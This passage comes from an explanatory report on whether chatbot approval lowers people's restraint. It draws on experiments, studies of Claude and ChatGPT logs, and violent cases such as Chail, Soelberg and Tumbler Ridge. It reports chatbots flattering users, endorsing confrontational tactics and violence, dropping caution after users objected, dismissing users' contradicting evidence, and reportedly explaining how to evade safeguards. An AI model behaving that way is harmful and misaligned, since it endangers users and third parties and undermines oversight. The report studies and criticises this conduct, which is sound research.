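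People trusted the AI less, but it influenced them just as much. This may be because someone told "you had every reason to be angry" can check the claim against his own feelings, and he already wants to believe it. Trust in the speaker may matter more when the listener can't judge the claim himself, as with a medical diagnosis.

People's opinions of machines are therefore a poor guide to how much machines influence them. In surveys by Bigman and Gray, people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions, but we cannot infer from this whether a machine's approval would affect them. Cheng and colleagues also cite experiments by Gallegos and others in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. If these results hold more widely, reminding users that they are talking to an AI will do little to weaken the effect of its approval.

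Approval and disapproval had larger effects on people who considered the source objective, whether they thought it was a person or an AI. We would expect this if people treat an objective source as an authorizing voice, because a neutral judge's approval counts for more than a supporter's. However, the researchers did not assign people to see the source as objective, so this belief may not have caused the larger effects. People may have called the source objective because they found its reply convincing.

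A chatbot might still gain influence if users think it more objective than a friend who knows them and has taken their side before. The label in this experiment could not test that, because the supposed human author was a stranger with no reason to favour anyone.

### Does a machine's permission excuse anyone?

People may act on permission partly because they expect others to blame them less. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested this expectation in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* They first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while 40 went to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some received advice from a person or GPT-4 to choose the selfish or the generous option, and the rest received none.

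A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. For each choice, a judge could spend up to 20 points of their own money on punishment, and every point spent took three from the person who had made the choice. The judges knew who had given the advice and what it had recommended, but did not read it. The table shows how much they spent punishing selfish choices.

| Advice before the selfish choice | From a person | From an AI |
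|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.35 points | 4.33 points |
| To be generous | 6.21 points | 6.03 points |

Without advice, the average punishment was 5.41 points. Selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it by about an eighth. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no difference to how much the judges paid to punish, although they assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser (38 points out of 100) than to an AI (36).

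Judges may have been lenient partly to reward people for following advice. They punished generous people a little more for ignoring selfish advice, though ignoring it is hard to see as wrongdoing. But following advice reduced punishment more for selfish choices than for generous ones, so the advice also seems to have served as a partial excuse.

The experiment probably overstates how much of an excuse a chatbot provides in ordinary life. Participants received advice they had not asked for, whereas the man with the angry message sought approval and might have asked again if the chatbot had refused. The experiment's judges had also lost nothing themselves, so the man's brother might be less forgiving than they were. Courts have not treated reliance on AI as a full defence either. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra mention a case in which a judge recommended a $15,000 fine for a lawyer who had relied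 on AI tools before submitting false information to a court.

The same paper cites a study by Aschauer and colleagues in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred a human adviser to an algorithm. If this preference is typical, people who turn to chatbots for approval may be looking less for someone to share the blame than for privacy or an answer late at night.

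### Letting the machine do it

A person who follows advice still performs the act himself. The die-roller who reads advice to report a six, for example, must still type the false number. A person can also hand the task to an AI, which may weaken restraint in a different way.

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra summarise experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people who could lie for profit were more dishonest when they delegated the task to an AI than when they did it themselves. People who set the AI a goal or chose the data it would learn from were more dishonest than those who had to write explicit rules. A rule such as "report a six whatever the die shows" is plainly an instruction to lie, while a goal such as making as much money as possible leaves the lie unstated.

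In this situation, nobody has to approve of anything. The man with the angry message might tell an AI assistant to make his brother apologise, and let it write and send whatever it predicts will work. He never decides to send a cruel message, so he has less to feel guilty about, even if he could have foreseen the result. An assistant that refused to approve of cruelty could still do harm if it carried out vague instructions. But the comparison between delegating and acting oneself does not show whether people feel freer to delegate wrongdoing to a machine than to another person.

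### What one message is worth

When the words are the same or nearly the same, people seem to give a machine's approval about as much weight as a stranger's. Nobody has found that they give it more. The main evidence comes from studies of small lies and imaginary disputes, and it doesn't rule out a moderate difference in either direction. Machines have usually had less influence than people when ordering someone to continue a boring task.

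Neither experiment on advice compared a chatbot with a friend. Both used an anonymous human source, but a man who doesn't ask a chatbot about his brother will probably ask someone he knows. In Montgomery and colleagues' experiment, a friend's approval or condemnation of a plan had nearly three times as large an effect as a stranger's on how much disapproval people expected from those close to them. A chatbot that counts for no more than a stranger would therefore count for less than a friend, at least in its effect on that expectation.

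Even if a chatbot's approval counts for less than a friend's, the chatbot isn't necessarily safer to ask. Suppose a friend's approval raises the chance that the man sends his message by 20 percentage points, and a chatbot's raises it by 10. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, people approved of 39% of the actions in general requests for advice, and chatbots approved of at least 58%. At those rates, if disapproval has no effect, asking the friend raises the chance by about 8 points on average and asking the chatbot raises it by about 6, so the friend is slightly riskier to ask. But if disapproval lowers the chance by as much as approval raises it, asking the friend lowers it by about 4 points on average, while asking the chatbot still raises it by nearly 2.

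The answer depends heavily on whether disapproval restrains people. In the die-rolling experiment, a stranger's advice to be honest did not reduce lying. But cautious passengers made students drive more safely than they did alone, and most of Milgram's participants stopped when two other people refused to go on. If a friend's objection works in the same way, then for someone who asks a chatbot instead, missing that objection may matter more than getting the chatbot's approval.

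## What happens in long private conversations?

The man with the angry message can talk to a chatbot about his brother every night for a month and get reasons that draw on everything he has told it. Nobody else hears the conversation or objects, and if he dislikes an answer, he can reword the question. The experiments on chatbot approval were too short to capture most of this. Records of real conversations are more useful here, although they cannot show what people would have done without the chatbot.

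### Asking Claude for permission

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might be replacing users' own judgement, among 1.5 million from one week in December 2025. One model screened out conversations where this was unlikely to arise, such as purely technical work. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on several four-level scales from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test with so few levels.

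One scale measured authority projection, in which a user treats the AI as a higher authority than themselves on what to think or do. Calling Claude the expert on some subject counted as mild, regularly telling it "you know better than me" as moderate, and complete submission as severe. Another scale, action distortion, measured how far users let the AI make decisions that depend on their own values. Asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, regularly delegating significant decisions as moderate, and delegating many decisions in different parts of life as severe.

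Two further scales covered value judgements, where users let Claude decide what is right, and reality distortion, where Claude confirms doubtful or false beliefs. On all the distortion scales, the researchers rated only the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what users valued or did next. Anthropic published the approximate rates.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
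| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |

Severe authority projection was more common than moderate, which suggests that the scale doesn't measure a single tendency. Many of the severe cases involved users who called Claude "Master" or "Daddy", and some of these were role play. The model also flagged users who made Claude call them master. The severe rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many people treat Claude as an authority that can give them permission to act.

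Some users asked outright for permission, even about eating and sleeping, using phrases such as "may I" and "do you approve". Requests classed as value judgements are closer to the angry message. People having affairs asked "am I justified", and people worried about something they had said at work asked "was I OK to say that?" Claude often gave a verdict, for example that a spouse was narcissistic or that the user had done the right thing. In one group of conversations it enthusiastically endorsed confrontational tactics, and users cited its judgements to justify increasingly aggressive actions against neighbours, relatives and business opponents. These descriptions come from a model's summaries of many conversations at once, and the researchers found that such summaries did not always match the conversations.

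The rates exclude the people who matter most for violence, because the screening also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent. They count conversations, so someone who asks every day is counted many times. They also average in many conversations about coding and office work. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

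Sharma and colleagues found signs in about one conversation in 5,600 that a user had acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it. One summary includes the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true rate may be higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to come back and tell the chatbot. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs of actual distortion were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or felt attached to it. Claude may have more influence over such users, but they may also be more likely to report back.

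Users liked these conversations at the time. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. This is partly by definition, because the researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still gave above-average ratings, and most of them continued to hold those beliefs.

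Training on such ratings would reward Claude for giving verdicts that people later regret. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 invented prompts, picking the replies it scored highest did not much change how common distorting replies were, so training with it would probably not have removed them.

### Nineteen users who reported harm

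The Stanford-led study *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* started from people who said a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers obtained logs from 19 users through a survey, a support group and journalists. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. One of the users had died by suicide. All 19 had shown delusional thinking, because the researchers left out logs without it.

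A language model labelled every message against 28 descriptions, such as "the user expresses suicidal intent". Two researchers then read every user message that the model had flagged as violent or suicidal, and confirmed 82 as violent and 69 as suicidal. For each confirmed message, they checked what the chatbot wrote within the next three messages. The paper reports percentages that include a slight statistical adjustment, and the counts below come from reversing its formula. The counts can overlap because a chatbot could respond in more than one of these ways.

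| What the chatbot did | After 82 violent messages | After 69 suicidal messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 50 (59.6%) | 47 (66.2%) |
| Discouraged the act | 14 (16.7%) | 40 (56.4%) |
| Encouraged the act or helped with it | 28 (33.3%) | 7 (9.9%) |

One sentence in the paper gives the rate at which chatbots encouraged violence as 17%, the figure quoted earlier in the comparison of real and simulated conversations. The paper's chart and introduction, and the researchers' summary, all give the rate as a third. The 17% is probably an error, since it matches the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence.

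Even the corrected figure is uncertain. The researchers read all the violent and suicidal messages themselves but had the model label the replies. They checked ten messages that the model had labelled as encouraging or helping with violence, and agreed with only three of the labels. If the same proportion held for the 28 cases in the table, the real number would be about eight. Labels on replies that directly follow a violent message may be more reliable, but nobody reported checking them separately. Only two users sent five or more violent messages, so a few people may account for much of the column. A single reply could also count twice if someone sent two violent messages close together.

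The difference between the columns is more reliable than any single figure. Chatbots discouraged suicide far more often than violence, and correcting for labeling errors would probably widen that gap, because the label for discouraging suicide was the more accurate of the two. Developers may have built stronger safeguards for suicide, but there were so few users that the difference could also reflect who they were and how they wrote.

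We can't apply any of these percentages to chatbot users in general, because people whom a chatbot calmed down have no reason to join a support group for those it harmed. For example, if 10,000 people told a chatbot about violent thoughts, it might encourage 100 of them and discourage the other 9,900. If 20 of the first group and 40 of the second later said that it harmed them, a study of those 60 people would find that the chatbot had encouraged a third of them, although the true rate was 1%. The study shows that chatbots sometimes encourage violence over long conversations, but we would need a random sample of users to learn how often.

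### What a long conversation adds

Repetition is the feature with the clearest theory behind it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a perfectly rational user who starts out unsure whether some claim is true. In each round, the user states an opinion, the chatbot mentions a fact, and the user updates their belief. Each fact is one and a half times as likely to come up if it points towards the truth as if it points away. A user who takes every reply at face value therefore multiplies the odds of a claim by 1.5 each time a reply supports it, and divides them by 1.5 each time a reply opposes it. After n more supporting replies than opposing ones,

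odds = 1.5ⁿ

A sycophantic chatbot picks, or invents, a fact that supports whatever the user has just said. The user then becomes more likely to say the same thing again, which brings another supporting reply. One supporting reply raises the user's confidence from 50% to 60%, and confidence passes 99% once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by twelve.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never became 99% sure of something false with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that always flattered them. Flattery in one reply in ten raised the rate. Users who knew the chatbot might flatter them made this mistake much less often, but still more often than users with an impartial one.

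The model is about beliefs rather than actions, and it treats every reply as new evidence, whereas a real person might give little weight to the fifth reply that makes the same point. Still, some evidence suggests that real conversations get worse as they go on. Most of the Claude conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion escalated, and chatbots' replies grew riskier over time in the tests with extremist users. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained chatbot use. Neither found clear long-term benefits for psychological or social health, but neither tested whether repeated approval makes people more likely to do harm.

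Three studies offer some evidence about reasons tailored to the user. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot that could mention only true facts still misled users by choosing the ones that supported their views. In the Stanford logs, the model labelled more than a third of chatbot messages as restating the user's own points, and a similar share as attributing great significance to the user or their ideas. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, arguments mattered more than flattery. A reason based on the man's own account of his childhood would plausibly influence him more than a general one, but none of these studies compared the two.

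Privacy could make a chatbot's approval more dangerous or less. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people tell chatbots things they might hesitate to tell another person. Someone too ashamed to ask a friend whether he may hit his brother could ask a chatbot, and might get approval that no friend would have given. But a private conversation has no audience to impress, which removes the pressure behind a dare. The Stanford researchers add that talking about thoughts of suicide or violence can help patients. So far, only argument supports the claim that privacy makes approval more dangerous.

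Some people make use of a chatbot's constant availability. The longest conversation in the Stanford logs had 5,067 messages. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had lost touch with reality after heavy chatbot use, and lost sleep was among the problems they described. Someone who is angry at three in the morning has time to calm down while waiting for a friend to wake up, but can message a chatbot immediately. The wait might prevent some harmful acts, though these studies did not test whether it does.

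The evidence that dissent matters comes mainly from experiments with people, such as Milgram's and those on drivers with cautious friends. The Claude records suggest that many heavy users have few people who might object. About a quarter of users who showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude had no working support from anyone else, although most had some. Having other people to talk to may not be enough. When one of the 19 users in the Stanford study presented articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted the chatbot's claims, the chatbot dismissed them. A chatbot can therefore weaken other people's objections, in addition to raising none itself.

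Finally, a user can keep asking until the answer is yes. If a chatbot approves with probability p each time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one approval in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot approved one request in five and each attempt were independent, a user who asked five times would have a 67% chance of getting approval at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A chatbot with a firm rule may refuse every version of a question, while one that gives way under pressure may become more likely to agree each time. In one group of conversations about medical and conspiracy claims, Claude abandoned its caution after users objected, so persistence sometimes works, but we can't tell from these conversations how often.

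The Stanford logs could have supplied better evidence, because when a ChatGPT user edits a question or asks for a new answer, the exported file keeps both versions as separate branches. But the researchers needed a single thread to analyse, so they kept one branch and discarded the rest. We also don't know how much weight someone gives a yes after four refusals. He may treat it as the answer he was owed, or he may realise that he kept asking until he got it.

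### Does approval come before intent?

A user may already want to do something before the chatbot approves of it, in which case the approval serves as permission. If the approval comes first, it may have helped to create the wish. The two may also develop together, and the records contain signs of all three patterns.

On moral questions, people usually seem to intend an action, or to have taken it, before they ask a chatbot about it. In the Claude conversations, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, and in most cases the potential for distortion stayed about the same throughout the conversation. People seemed to want repeated reassurance about one situation, as the man with the angry message might. When the conversation was about beliefs, users instead brought a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and they returned with a larger one.

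The table of replies to violent and suicidal messages cannot show whether the user's stated intention or the chatbot's encouragement came first, because it covers only what followed the user's message. Other figures in the same study suggest that encouragement did not always follow a stated intention. The model labelled 179 chatbot messages as encouraging or helping with violence. At most 84 of these can have come within three messages of the 28 violent statements that received such a reply, so more than half came at other times. Some may have followed milder remarks or continued an earlier discussion. Many may also be errors, because the researchers confirmed few of these labels when they checked.

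Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of the same 19 users to study the order of events more directly. The labelling model had marked 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs far better than one in which users influenced chatbots but chatbots did not influence users. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots' effect on users lasted longer. The chatbots' own earlier messages also made them likely to keep endorsing the delusion.

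*The Dynamics of Delusion* is the best evidence that a user's and a chatbot's messages can become more delusional together, but "influence" in the paper means that one side's messages helped to predict the other's. If a user slept less each night and became steadily more unwell, both sides' messages might become more delusional without the chatbot having caused the decline. The paper also tracks beliefs rather than plans to hurt anyone.

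A person's history seems to matter too. Shimgekar and colleagues had a language model imitate Reddit users, based on their old posts, and talk to other models for 34 turns. Delusional language increased when the imitated user had often posted about experiences such as paranoia or hearing voices, and stayed level or fell when the user had not. Instructing the chatbot to take the current level of delusional language into account greatly reduced the increase, so the chatbot's replies also contributed. However, each imitation was based on only five posts, and a model told to stay in character may exaggerate in ways a person would not.

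The people Yang and colleagues interviewed often remembered starting with practical tasks and only later turning to the chatbot for emotional support or to develop ambitious theories. Several then did things they had presumably not planned at the start, such as contacting outsiders or pursuing patents. Their memories may be inaccurate, and people who feel a chatbot misled them may underestimate their own contribution to the conversations. But if they remember correctly, a person can start using a chatbot without wanting its approval.

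A belief formed in this way can also give someone a motive. One user in the Stanford study believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and said he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him. He had stated his intention before this reply, so the reply did not create it. But the chatbot accepted the belief behind it, and may have helped him form that belief earlier.

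The simple threshold account assumes that approval lowers restraint but leaves motive unchanged. That may be reasonable for a single reply, but not for months of conversation. With a motive of 3, the man still held back when one approving reply lowered his restraint from 7 to 5. But if each evening's conversation also adds 0.1 to his motive, it will pass 5 after three weeks and he will send the message.

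## What do the records show in cases of violence?

Chat logs alone rarely show what a user did next. After an attack, police, lawyers and journalists investigate, and they may find out when the plan began and what else was happening in the attacker's life. A chatbot's approval could have no effect on someone who had already decided to attack. A chatbot could also help create the motive without mentioning violence. The questions below help distinguish these cases.

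| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Did the person intend violence before using the chatbot? | If so, the chatbot did not create the intention, though it may have strengthened it |
| Did the chatbot approve of the act or urge it? | A chatbot can agree with someone's feelings or suspicions without approving of violence |
| Did it discourage the act? | Lawyers who are suing a company have little reason to quote such replies |
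| Did it give practical help? | Help can make an attack easier without affecting the decision to attack |
| What other influences were there, including illness? | They may explain the act without the chatbot |
| Who is the source of the account? | A judge has heard both sides, while a plaintiff has heard one and chosen the worst passages |

A court's findings deserve the most weight, followed by complete chat logs. A guilty plea establishes what the defendant did, but usually not what influenced him. Most of the recent cases are civil suits that no court has yet decided, so the available records are the plaintiffs' allegations and the companies' replies.

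### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. For just over three weeks he had been talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika. The best account of the case is *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), which the judge gave after hearing psychiatric evidence over six days.

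Chail intended to act long before he started using the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that he formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre of Indians at Amritsar. That spring he applied for police and military jobs, some to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. Gizmodo reported that prosecutors claimed he had not decided to act until he told the chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with these dates.

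The chatbot approved of the plan but objected to part of it. The table gives the most relevant exchanges. The 17 December reply comes from The Journal's (2023) report of the prosecution's account in court, and the rest come from Hilliard.

| December 2021 | What Chail wrote | How the chatbot replied |
|---|---|---|
| 11th | He would probably die achieving his purpose | It wanted to prevent that, and his purpose was to live |
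| 13th | Was he mad, delusional or insecure? | It did not think so |
| 17th | His purpose was to assassinate the Queen | "that's very wise" |
| 22nd | Could he go after his target earlier than planned? | That would be all right |
| 24th | He would die the next day | It would never let that happen, but they would be united in death |

Two psychiatrists who disagreed about Chail's diagnosis both thought these replies might have influenced him. The one who treated him believed he was psychotic and especially vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist did not think he was psychotic, but said the chatbot's support might have reinforced his intentions.

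The relationship may have influenced Chail as much as the approval did. He said the prospect of being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motivating factor. That would have added to his motive, or at least made him less afraid of dying. A chatbot that condemned the assassination but promised to love him forever might have had the same effect.

Many other things influenced Chail. He was lonely and depressed, the army had raised concerns about his health, and Hilliard accepted that he was autistic and had become psychotic by the day of the attack. Since childhood he had seen and heard figures he called angels, and he said they encouraged him too. He came to believe that Sarai was one of them, so it is hard to separate what the chatbot wrote from what he imagined. Hilliard nevertheless found that the idea of killing the Queen came before his illness and was not a product of it.

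The chatbot may also have helped to end the attack. Chail told police that while hiding in the grounds he remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live, so he gave himself up. Hilliard accepted this account. Chail gave it two months later, when he had good reason to present himself as having changed his mind, but it matches the chatbot's reply of 11 December.

Two of Chail's remarks bear on whether he would have acted without the chatbot. Hours before the attack, he wrote to his sister that not much could have stopped him. After his arrest, he guessed that he would not have gone ahead if the Ministry of Defence Police had given him a job. He did not describe the chatbot as decisive in either remark. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a secure hospital.

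### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Police say Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025 at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). The estate said the suit was the first against an AI company over harm to a third party, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025).

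Soelberg had posted videos of his conversations on YouTube, so the estate's lawyers had a record of them to draw on. According to The Verge Today, the lawyers say ChatGPT told him he was "100% being monitored and targeted". Mother Jones (2026) reports that when he accused his mother of trying to poison him, ChatGPT called it a "betrayal". He seems to have raised that suspicion himself, and the chatbot agreed with it.

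This is a change of belief more than permission. A man who thinks his mother is trying to kill him has a new motive, and may also feel entitled to defend himself without being told that killing her would be acceptable. The conversations the son made public include no discussion of killing her, so there is no published evidence that ChatGPT approved of it. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest of the conversations.

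Soelberg also had a history of mental health struggles, according to Hawkinson (2025). To judge how much ChatGPT contributed, we would need to know whether he suspected his mother before he began discussing her with it. His own estate filed a second suit on 29 December 2025. In Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, the estate's lawyers argue that ChatGPT "encouraged and convinced" him to commit murder, which goes well beyond anything in the public conversations. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the first suit and keep improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

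### The Texas teenager

In December 2024, two families sued Character.AI in a federal court in Texas. One family's autistic son, then 17, had complained to one of the app's characters about his parents' limits on his screen time. In a screenshot the family produced, the character replied that it was sometimes not surprised to read about children killing their parents after years of abuse, that things like these limits helped it understand why, and that it had no hope for his parents.

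This treats killing as an understandable response to a household rule, which is closer to permission than anything in Soelberg's public conversations. But the boy had not said in that exchange that he wanted to kill anyone, and he did not try to. His parents alleged that he became violent towards them after he started using the app, including when they took his phone away. The screenshot is good evidence of what the character wrote, but the claim that the app made him violent depends on his parents' account of how he changed. Losing the phone could explain some of the outbursts.

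Character.AI declined to discuss the suit but said it was building a more restrictive version for teenagers. Google, which the families also sued, said it had played no part in designing or running the app. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle several families' suits, including cases in Texas. A settlement avoids a trial, so no court decides what caused the boy's behaviour.

### Approval in the cases of 2026

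The best-documented cases that emerged or reached court in 2026 differ greatly in what the chatbot reportedly did and in how strong the evidence is.

| Case | What the chatbot reportedly did | Main source | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking, Pittsburgh | Helped a man justify his thinking | Court documents | He pleaded guilty in March |
| Stalking, "Jane Doe" | Told a man he was justified | Her court filing | She sued OpenAI in the spring |
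| Armed mission, Miami | Sent a man on it | Wrongful-death suit | Suit against Google filed in March |
| Suspected poisoning, North Carolina | Fed a wife's mistrust and answered questions about poison | Husband's suit, with screenshots | Charges against her dropped in April; he sued OpenAI in November |
| Shooting, Florida State University | Answered practical questions | Chat logs | OpenAI asked a court to dismiss one suit in September; Florida is also suing |
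| Shooting, Tumbler Ridge | Discussed violence and weapons, and reportedly praised a device | Unnamed sources and a court ruling | OpenAI sought dismissal in September; a judge has ordered the release of most of the logs |

The two stalking cases come closest to showing permission. The Pittsburgh man admitted stalking and violently threatening 11 women. According to Mother Jones, court documents say he relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" to justify his thinking. His plea is reliable evidence of what he did, but the court did not have to decide whether he would have done it without ChatGPT.

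In the other case, a woman suing as Jane Doe says ChatGPT told her stalker that she was manipulative and that he was a "rational, justified actor". IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* reports that a court had found him unfit to stand trial. Illness is therefore an obvious alternative explanation for his behaviour, though it may also have made him more receptive to such statements. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI said it had suspended the accounts and trained ChatGPT to calm such conversations and guide people towards help.

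The suit in the Miami case alleges that Google's Gemini exploited a Florida man's attachment to it and sent him on a series of delusional missions. He was armed on one of them and, according to the suit, close to carrying out a mass-casualty attack near the airport. No attack took place, and he later died by suicide. Google told reporters that its safeguards "generally perform well" but that AI models are not perfect. If the allegation is accurate, Gemini gave the man instructions and he had no plan of his own for it to approve, which would make this case quite unlike Chail's.

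It can be hard to say what a chatbot has approved of, as in the North Carolina case. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT acted as an echo chamber for his wife's mistrust of him and then helped her plan to poison him. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that she had said she was asking about poison to protect herself, because he might poison her. ChatGPT told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason". It was approving of caution if she was sincere and of a purpose she had invented if she was not, though even then the reassurance might have eased her conscience.

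Nobody has established which it was, or that anyone tried to poison Gates at all. Prosecutors had charged his wife with attempted murder but dropped the case for insufficient evidence. OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police.

### Information without approval

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors say the accused, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT for advice on weapons, timing and location. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers available in public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Fortune, 2026).

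The published parts of the logs are broadly consistent with this. A local television station obtained the conversations from a state attorney's office, and Mother Jones describes the findings. ChatGPT answered a practical question minutes before the shooting and offered to tailor its answer further, but it did not approve of an attack in any reported reply. Ikner had also written about suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in court. A person who had heard all this might have guessed what he was planning, but failing to notice a plan is a different fault from approving of it.

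Florida's attorney general thinks the distinction matters little. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Askins, 2026) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. People can be guilty of helping a killer without telling him he is right. The attorney general's office began a criminal investigation in April 2026 and sued OpenAI in June. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that in September the office asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until the company had added more safeguards.

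OpenAI's defence in one victim's suit concerns what the company knew more than whether ChatGPT expressed approval. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned. AI companies have also argued in pending cases that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of one of the men killed disputes this.

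Two other attackers seem to have used ChatGPT mainly for information. One was a suicidal veteran who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity. The other was a Finnish boy who stabbed three girls at his school that May, after making hundreds of queries during nearly four months of preparation. OpenAI has not commented on his case.

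Information can still affect someone's willingness to act. A threat assessor with psychiatric expertise told Mother Jones of half a dozen recent cases in which practical answers gave insecure people "a feeling of power". On the threshold account, the answers would have added to their motive. The cases are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the chatbots also expressed approval. A friendly tone alone does not show approval of violence. When the magazine's reporter told ChatGPT he was planning some rapid shooting practice, it gave him tips and encouragement, but he had not mentioned wanting to hurt anyone.

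### Tumbler Ridge

The killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have led to the most litigation of any of these cases, and the evidence about them may soon improve. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at a secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence, but she opened another.

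The claim that ChatGPT expressed approval to the Tumbler Ridge shooter comes mainly from *Mother Jones*. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes the magazine's November report that ChatGPT called a weapon-related device the shooter made "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. The magazine had earlier reported that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards. The Brandon Sun's *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the earlier article did not disclose its sources and that the November one relied on unnamed people. The magazine's parent company is also suing OpenAI over copyright. The reports may be accurate, but the sourcing and the lawsuit are reasons to wait for the logs before relying on them.

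OpenAI tried to keep the logs sealed. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company also would not give them to the provincial government. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered their release on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. In her ruling, which supports part of the reporting, she refers to "tactical advice and operational guidance" and says ChatGPT allegedly produced violent sexual fantasies for a user who had said she was a minor with mental health problems.

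Even if ChatGPT praised the device, that may not have been approval of the shooting, because the conversation may not have revealed what the device was for. The praise would matter much more if Van Rootselaar had already described her plan in the same conversation. The dates will also matter, because a plan she formed before June 2025 could not have come from anything ChatGPT wrote on the second account.

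She had shown warning signs well before then. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and drug abuse, had been hospitalized against her will, and had been heavily involved with violent and extremist material online. In 2023 police went to her home after she started a fire, and at one point they took guns from the house and later returned them. Any of these could have contributed to the attack, alone or together.

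The New York Times (2026) reports that victims' families filed seven suits in April and survivors another 30 in September, and that the province has also sued. These suits may not establish how ChatGPT's replies affected her, because the survivors' central complaint is that OpenAI did not warn the police when it closed her first account, and they could win on that point without a ruling on the replies' influence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September to have the suits dismissed.

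### Would they have acted anyway?

No public record establishes that any of these people would have held back without a chatbot's approval. In Chail's case, the evidence suggests he would have acted without it. The Florida State suspect asked a practical question minutes before the shooting, by which time the gunman had almost certainly made up his mind. Too little is public about the Tumbler Ridge case to say whether a chatbot's approval made a difference.

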